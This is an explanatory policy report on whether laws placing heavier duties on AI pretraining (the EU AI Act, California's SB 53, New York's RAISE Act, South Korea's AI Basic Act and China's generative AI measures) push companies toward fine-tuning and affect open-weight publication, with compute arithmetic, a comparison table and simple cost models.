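# Does regulating pretraining push companies towards fine-tuning, and how does it affect the publication of open-weight models?

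## What do pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights mean, and what is the claim?

Companies build large AI models in stages. One company may pretrain a model, which means training it from scratch on an enormous body of text, and another may then fine-tune it, which means training it further for its own purposes. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, put heavier duties on the company that pretrains a model than on the company that adapts it. Critics and some defenders of these rules have asked whether this difference leads companies to adapt existing models instead of training new ones, and whether it makes the developers of new models more or less willing to publish them for others to adapt.

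### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general knowledge and skills, including grammar, facts, programming languages and some reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

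Fine-tuning is any further training of a model that already exists. The model a company starts from is its base model, whether or not it has had further training since pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Continued pretraining repeats the pretraining method on a large amount of general or specialist text, such as case law.

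No sharp technical line separates pretraining from fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that both use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. Lawmakers who want to treat the two differently therefore have to choose where to draw the line.

In 2026, Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, released a heavily customised version of an existing model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company started from Qwen3.5-397B, published by the Chinese company Alibaba, and retrained all of its weights in several stages, including reinforcement learning. The average score on the company's set of benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5. The team estimated the chip costs of the final three-week run at under $450,000, but the whole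 programme, including staff, experiments and reusable infrastructure, cost about $40 million.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These outputs can serve as training data in any of the stages above. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, a position paper from the investment firm a16z, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) describe a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked solutions from DeepSeek's own reasoning system. They estimate that the final run cost under $1,000, while the research behind those solutions very likely cost millions. The student model gains much of the teacher's ability without anyone repeating the teacher's pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about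 ten times. Distillation still requires someone to pretrain a capable teacher.

### How much computation each stage takes

Laws that single out large models often measure them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a simple estimate is:

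training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out this count, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to companies that need to work out their obligations under the AI Act. The guidelines also allow a hardware method, in which a company multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it reached.

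The estimate is rough because it leaves out some of the computation, such as the part that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% higher for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% higher for one with 70 billion. Both gaps are within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts, so they matter mainly to a company close to a legal threshold.

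Take a model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 15,000. Since the number of parameters is the same both times, the ratio is simply the ratio of the tokens, and it is easy to see how the share grows as the further training gets more ambitious:

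| Training of a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Very heavy continued pretraining | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a modest dataset | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007% |

Most fine-tuning sits near the bottom of that table. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it usually takes under 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes under 0.01%. Reinforcement learning can take much more, partly because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which the simple formula does not count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning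 rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The larger model is still only a hundredth the size of the one in the worked example, so 28% is not an estimate for commercial systems, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that everything after pretraining uses a negligible amount of compute.

### Open weights, and why fine-tuners need them

A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own computers and sell access to the model over the internet, through an API. Or it can publish the weights so that anyone may download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

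"Open source" is a stronger term than "open weights", and people use it loosely. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a range from hosted access, through open-weight models, to fully open models, whose weights, code and training data are all public and whose users face no restrictions. The European Commission's reading of "free and open-source" falls between open-weight and fully open. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A model with downloadable weights therefore doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The developer can keep the training data private, so outsiders may know little about what went into a model that does qualify.

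Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a company that wants to fine-tune somebody else's model needs either a copy of the weights or the owner's cooperation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes both routes. Many companies download a model from a public hub or use one through a hosting provider. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reportedly held over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Other companies go through the original developer's API. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the paid version, in which the customer cleans and uploads its data, the provider does the training on its own machines, and the customer pays one fee for the fine-tuning and another for using the result.

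With paid fine-tuning, the provider decides which models customers may fine-tune and how. Williams and colleagues note that developers already cap the rate of fine-tuning and forbid some kinds in their terms. A company that holds the weights can train the model on any data it likes, for as long as it can pay for the chips. Retraining on the scale of the Thomson project was possible because Alibaba had already published a strong model.

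### How a rule can attach to pretraining

A compute threshold is the most direct way to regulate pretraining. Duties begin once training compute passes a set amount, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter model above falls below that threshold. A company planning a model twice as large, trained on the same data, would know before training that it would exceed the threshold.

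Lawmakers can also impose duties about training data, such as respecting copyright reservations and publishing a summary of the data. The burden grows with the amount and variety of data. A company that pretrains a model has to account for trillions of tokens from across the internet. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model and takes on these duties has to account only for the data it added.

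Other rules require developers to test for dangerous abilities, assess risks, notify a regulator or wait for its permission before releasing a model. These rules are less closely tied to pretraining, because fine-tuned models are released too. They favour fine-tuning only if the law exempts modified models or sets lighter requirements for them. For example, Williams and colleagues suggest letting the fine-tuner show that its version stays within the bounds of the original developer's safety case.

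### The claim has two links

The argument that such rules reshape the industry combines two claims, and one can be true without the other.

- **Substitution:** duties on pretraining make fine-tuning cheaper by comparison, so some companies that would have pretrained a model fine-tune an existing one instead.
- **Publication:** the same duties change how many developers publish their weights.

Companies' use of fine-tuning and the publication of open-weight models affect each other. If developers stop publishing the weights of strong models, companies that want to avoid pretraining will have fewer good base models to fine-tune, and more of them will have to pay for access.

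Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to keep the thresholds but close the loophole, give the clearest statement of substitution. They imagine a developer that owns a model below the compute threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer takes the "less-burdensome route" and fine-tunes the old model on general-purpose data. Their scenario is hypothetical, and it concerns a company building on its own earlier model, which is a different decision from giving up pretraining and adopting someone else's. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, the model developer Cohere makes the broader point that developers may game a compute threshold instead of dealing with risks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worry that placing duties only on the original developer would give a "free pass"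 to the specialists who adapt its model.

Sceptics mostly accept that the incentive could exist but doubt that it explains much. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says companies are looking for alternatives to bigger pretraining runs because returns are diminishing and good data is limited. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points to rising training costs and competition from open-weight models. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the choice between pretraining and fine-tuning depends on how much specialist data a company has, how different its field is from ordinary web text, and what scale and speed it needs. Chen and colleagues explain the Thomson project by cost and the wish to control their own model. Appenzeller and Perault question whether the incentive exists, because a startup that fine-tunes or distils could also exceed the threshold if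 a law adds the original developer's training costs to its own.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, write that compute-based rules could make it "less attractive for companies to release in-scope models". This is a passing caveat in a forecast, and it applies to closed releases as much as open ones. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, warned that safety rules could centralise power, and called for regulating high-risk applications and supporting open-source development. Williams and colleagues give a more specific reason for concern: many of the measures that would hold a developer responsible for later modifications, such as monitoring what customers do, are impractical once anyone can download the weights.

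Others expect less harm to publication, or even a gain. The AI news outlet Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. If that is right, they would leave publishers of smaller models largely unaffected. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* analyses a game in which a developer's choice of openness responds to the regulator's threshold and penalty, so the effect on publication depends on how the rule is designed. The EU's rules push in both directions, because they excuse open-source developers from some paperwork but withdraw that exemption from any model with systemic risk.

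## Which laws treat a firm that pretrains differently from one that fine-tunes?

The European Union, California, New York, South Korea and China all have rules for companies that develop large AI models. The EU has the most detailed test for when a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties, and very little fine-tuning meets it. California and New York count fine-tuning compute, but their definitions probably leave out a company that fine-tunes a model it did not pretrain, unless the fine-tuning itself uses an enormous amount of compute. South Korea's law barely distinguishes between pretraining and fine-tuning. China is the exception, because fine-tuning a model there appears to subject a company to the heavier duties.

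### What the EU requires of a company that trains a model

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere. Offering a model through an API counts as putting it on the market, and so does using it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for customers. A company that pretrains a model and never releases it may therefore still be a provider.

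The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. To make this easier for companies to check, the European Commission added a compute threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low. It is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example used 63 times as much. The criterion is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and they could cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23.

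According to the European Commission's summary of the rules, every provider has to:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) can request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting reservations of rights;
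- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Some of these duties fall away for open-source models that don't pose systemic risk.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, because it presumes that such a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

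These additional duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the "large pre-training run". Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model and adds to its compute total. This limits the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a developer improves an old model to avoid training a new one above the threshold. A developer that had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP could add another 3.7 × 10^24 before reaching the threshold of 10^25, whereas a new model trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed it. The incentive to improve an old model therefore exists in the EU only while the old and new compute together stay below the threshold.

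To check a model against the 10^25 threshold, providers have to count nearly all the compute that contributed to its abilities. If a company privately generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute spent on failed experiments, safety evaluations and training reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning) does not count. The compute used to train a teacher model for distillation is also excluded, so a company near the threshold has a reason to distil.

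The transitional rules also favour older models. A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire life. A company that keeps training its own older model therefore seems to have more time than one that has pretrained a replacement, but this advantage ends in less than a year.

### Notification and enforcement

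A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must track the model's total compute throughout its life, because later fine-tuning could push it over the threshold.

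The provider can argue in its notice that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not remove the classification just because the provider has added safeguards. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any company with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same €15 million ceiling, so a small company that pretrains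 a model risks a larger share of its turnover than a large one.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and proceedings work. The Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. It can demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

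The Commission has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July. A team that small will probably concentrate on the largest providers. If so, a mid-sized company deciding whether to pretrain faces a smaller expected penalty than the maximum fine suggests, though it must still pay for compliance.

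Providers can reduce the uncertainty by following the EU's code of practice, a set of measures that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, and can expect more requests for information. Formal technical standards would give companies stronger legal protection, but the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

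### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this structure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It mainly postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it rewrote one paragraph about codes of practice and removed the Commission's power to give such a code general legal validity. It also capped some fines for mid-sized companies at the lower of two amounts, but not the fines for providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise concludes that the regulation does not suspend or defer the duties on these models.

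In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. It had not committed to doing so, but it had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

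The Commission can move the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Omnibus kept this procedure. A higher threshold would free some pretrainers from the heaviest duties and so reduce the advantage of fine-tuning. If the threshold stays the same while ordinary training runs grow, more companies will face those duties when they pretrain.

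### The one-third rule

The AI Act's preamble recognises that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but the Act doesn't say when this makes the fine-tuner a provider. The Commission answered that question in its guidelines. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses this comparison:

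compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold of a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning usually takes under 1% of the original compute, so an ordinary project would need more than thirty times as much compute to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model, and because it didn't want to discourage companies from modifying small models.

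The test requires the modifier to know how much compute went into the original. If the original developer hasn't told it, the modifier has to estimate the amount, for instance from the number of parameters and training tokens. If it can't do that either, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a systemic-risk model this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, and for any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23. The difference can be very large:

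| Original model | Line if the original compute is known | Line if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic-risk model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the middle row, the threshold is lower by a factor of 63 if the original developer keeps its training compute secret. The modifier would reach it after training on about 79 billion tokens, well within the range of a serious continued-pretraining project. A company planning heavy fine-tuning therefore has a reason to choose a base model whose developer publishes its training compute, or at least the figures needed to estimate it.

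Above the line, the new provider's duties depend on the base model. If the base model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. A non-EU company must also appoint a representative. If the base model does pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

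A company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model with 33% of the original compute has no duties as a model provider, while one that uses 34% has to evaluate the model, manage its risks, report incidents and secure it. This gives companies a reason to stay just below a third, but so few projects use close to that much compute that the threshold can't explain much of what companies do today.

The rules are less clear when the base model used just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is 37.5% of the original, so the second company becomes a provider. The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind any existing weights a company starts from, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. On that reading, the second company has made a systemic-risk model, although its own training used only 30% of the threshold.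 If it had added 2.5 × 10^24 instead, the total would still exceed 10^25, but the company would not be a provider because the addition would be 31% of the original. The guidelines don't work through either case.

They do address fine-tuning through an API, but only briefly. In deciding who has modified the model, the Commission may look at who controls the weights, which would often be the original developer. A customer that buys fine-tuning as a service therefore has less reason to worry about the one-third rule than a company that downloads a model and retrains it.

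The rest of the Act still applies to fine-tuners. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool may have duties because of what the tool does, whether it fine-tuned the underlying model or pretrained it. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies can plan around the one-third rule for now. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

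### When the original developer stays out of the EU

A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and another company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that built the model into its product becomes the provider instead.

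That company is worse off than a fine-tuner. The Commission requires a modifier to document only its own changes, but the guidelines set no such limit for this company. It may therefore have to describe how somebody else trained the model and summarise training data it has never seen. If the model poses systemic risk, the company would presumably take on the duties that apply to such models as well.

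A European company that wants to avoid pretraining can fine-tune a base model almost as much as it likes without becoming a provider, as long as the model's developer offers it in the EU. If the model's terms exclude the EU, using it at all could give the company a pretrainer's duties, even though the company lacks a pretrainer's knowledge of the model. A cautious company would then choose a different model or train its own.

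### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

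California's and New York's frontier AI laws now share their main definitions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Foundation models are a broad category, close to the EU's general-purpose models.

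Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. As Cooley points out, a model can therefore become a frontier model after pretraining. For example, a developer that pretrains with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and is covered.

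The laws are less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The natural reading is that the company's own compute has to exceed 10^26 operations. A company that applies 10^24 operations of fine-tuning to a model that took 2 × 10^26 would then be outside both laws.

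Someone could argue instead that a fine-tuner inherits the whole total, because the definition of a frontier model adds the original run to the later training. Appenzeller and Perault have a similar worry, that startups could exceed a threshold because of other people's training costs. But under that reading, anyone who ran a small fine-tuning job on a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and the words about the person's own computing power would have little effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That list doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the summary doesn't settle the point.

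The natural reading also leaves a gap when two companies divide the training. If one company pretrains with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25, the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that many operations itself. The laws might then cover neither company, though they would cover the same model if one company had done all the training.

New York's original version would also have covered certain models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed this provision, along with the thresholds based on cost. A company can now distil a frontier model in New York without being covered if its own training stays under 10^26 operations.

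Under New York's amended RAISE Act, how heavy a developer's duties are depends on its revenue. The earlier version defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the amendment passed, predicted that lawmakers would replace this with California's test of $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the final version uses revenue.

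All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a covered company that heavily fine-tunes its own model has to report again. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the authorities summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use. Companies must report safety incidents within 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's.

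These laws give most companies little reason to fine-tune instead of pretraining. They apply only to companies that plan a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and those with revenue under $500 million face only the lighter duties. A company that can pay for such a run is unlikely to give it up to avoid publishing a report. The incentive is stronger for large developers close to the compute threshold, but most of them have already built the safety teams that the laws require.

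### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties depend on the cumulative compute used to train an AI system, and the government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. For the duties to apply, the system must also use highly advanced technology and have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the science ministry didn't think any existing system met all of these conditions.

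The Act requires an "AI business operator" responsible for such a system to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The term includes both companies that develop AI and companies that build products or services on somebody else's AI.

The word "cumulative" suggests that the compute used for fine-tuning is added to the compute used to train the base model. The Act has no equivalent of the one-third rule, and it does not divide the safety duties between the original developer and a company that retrains the model. On its wording alone, a company that fine-tuned a covered model and offered the result in South Korea could have the same duties as the original developer, though the ministry may interpret the Act more narrowly. Administrative fines are capped at 30 million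 won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least the first year. A rule with such a high threshold and such small penalties probably won't change many companies' training plans.

### China

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since 15 August 2023 and contain no compute threshold. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The measures do not cover a company that only does research or only uses a model internally.

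Filing is the more demanding of two procedures. The company submits an assessment of the training data and the model's output to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office then reviews it. The less demanding procedure, registration with the local office, is open to an application that directly calls a model that has already been through filing, through an API or otherwise. The application must show users which model it relies on and that model's filing number.

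A company that fine-tunes a model seems to need to file it rather than register it, because the company is no longer directly calling the filed model, and the original assessment is little evidence of how the new version behaves. However, the regulator's national notices on registration don't mention fine-tuning, so local offices have some room to decide how much a company can change a model before it has to file. The measures also apply the same data rules to "pre-training" and "optimisation training", and require the data and base models to come from lawful sources.

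The regulator had accepted 302 services for filing by the end of 2024, and local offices had registered 105 applications. By November 2025 there were more than 600 filings and more than 300 registrations. Registrations grew faster, from about a quarter of the combined total to about a third. Companies may be choosing registration because it is the easier procedure, but its share would also grow if good models became cheaper to call. The counts don't measure the choice between pretraining and fine-tuning, because the filed services include models of both kinds.

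The incentive in China therefore differs from that in the EU. A Chinese company avoids a national review by leaving a filed model unchanged. If it does any training, fine-tuning has little regulatory advantage over pretraining, except that the company has less data to account for.

### The rules side by side

In the table, "fine-tuner" means a company that modifies a model it did not pretrain. The entries for California, New York, South Korea and China rely partly on the most natural reading of each text, because those rules address fine-tuners less directly than the EU's guidelines do.

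| Law | Trigger | Duties of the pretrainer | Duties of the fine-tuner | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP and able to generate text, speech, images or video (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data, EU representative | None up to a third of the original compute; above that, the same duties, limited to the modification | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
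| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None up to a third of the original compute; above that, the full systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework | Probably none unless its own compute exceeds 10^26 | 1 January 2026 |
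| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Probably none unless its own compute exceeds 10^26 | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP in total, plus conditions on technology and impact | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | Possibly the same; the Act does not divide the duties | 22 January 2026 |
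| China, Interim Measures | Public generative AI service that can influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Probably filing; registration only if it calls a filed model unchanged | 15 August 2023 |

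## When is a compliance cost large enough to change the choice?

Under the EU's rules, a company that pretrains a model has compliance costs that an ordinary fine-tuner avoids. Whether this changes a company's plans depends on how much it expected to gain by pretraining. The company will pretrain if:

value of a new model − cost of training it − compliance cost > value of a fine-tuned model − cost of fine-tuning − compliance cost

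Putting the compliance costs on one side gives a simpler test:

advantage of pretraining > extra compliance cost of pretraining

The advantage of pretraining is what the company would gain by pretraining instead of fine-tuning if neither choice carried any duties. It includes benefits that are hard to price, such as control over the model. Any cost that the company would pay either way does not affect the comparison. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reaches the same result in a formal model, provided the shared cost is not so large that the company does neither.

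Suppose that pretraining costs €2 million more in compliance than fine-tuning does, and that three companies are deciding what to do:

| Company | Advantage of pretraining before the rule | After the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 million | €98 million | Pretrains, as before |
| B | €1 million | −€1 million | Switches to fine-tuning |
| C | −€20 million | −€22 million | Fine-tunes, as before |

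Only B switches. The rule costs A €2 million, B €1 million and C nothing. B's loss is the advantage it gives up by switching, which is smaller than the compliance cost it avoids.

The number of companies that switch therefore depends on how many were close to indifferent. If pretraining's financial advantage over fine-tuning were spread evenly between −€50 million and €50 million across 100 companies, a €2 million difference in compliance costs would lead two of them to switch. Many more would switch if most companies found the options almost equally attractive. The developer of the base model may also pass some of its compliance costs on to fine-tuners, which would make the difference smaller.

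A company's second model usually costs less to bring into compliance than its first. Once the company has a copyright policy, an EU representative and a team that knows the rules, it pays mainly for the work specific to each model, such as testing. An established developer therefore faces a lower compliance cost for its next model than a company considering its first pretraining run.

### Fixed costs and small developers

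A compliance cost of €2 million is 40% of a small company's €5 million training budget and 0.4% of a large company's €500 million budget. If each company's advantage from pretraining equals 10% of its budget, the small company switches to fine-tuning because the compliance cost exceeds its €500,000 advantage. The large company keeps pretraining because its advantage is €50 million. If compliance instead cost 2% of the budget, the small company would pay €100,000 and the large one €10 million, and neither would switch.

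The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows a similar pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the law's costs and finds that these costs are smaller than either side of the debate suggests. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%. Companies stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data is a small part of those costs. The evidence is stronger that the burden fell on small companies and that large ones benefited from the resulting market concentration.

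Putting the same duties on fine-tuners would remove the incentive to switch, but it could do more harm to competition. Williams and colleagues warn that high compliance costs could keep small downstream developers out of the market or force them to leave.

Compute thresholds spare many small developers the heaviest duties. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million. If costs rise in proportion to compute, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a higher estimate of tens of millions of euros for training a model at the threshold. By either estimate, the company with the €5 million budget would owe only the basic duties of a provider, which are unlikely to cost €2 million. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, because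 a fixed threshold then covers smaller budgets.

### Stopping just below a threshold

A threshold also gives companies an incentive to train slightly smaller models. Suppose that crossing 10^25 FLOP adds €2 million in compliance costs, and that without the law, a company would choose a training run slightly above the threshold. Trimming the run to stay below it costs the company very little, because the last few per cent of compute were barely worth their price, but deeper cuts cost much more.

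One simple way to represent this is to set the loss at €50 million multiplied by the square of the share cut:

- A company whose ideal run is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has to cut 9%. It loses about €0.4 million and saves €2 million, so it stops at the threshold.
- A company whose ideal run is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has to cut a third. It would lose €5.6 million, so it crosses the threshold and complies.

The two costs are equal at an ideal run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. With these numbers, every company with an ideal run between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would stop at the threshold. If companies behave like this, models should cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above it.

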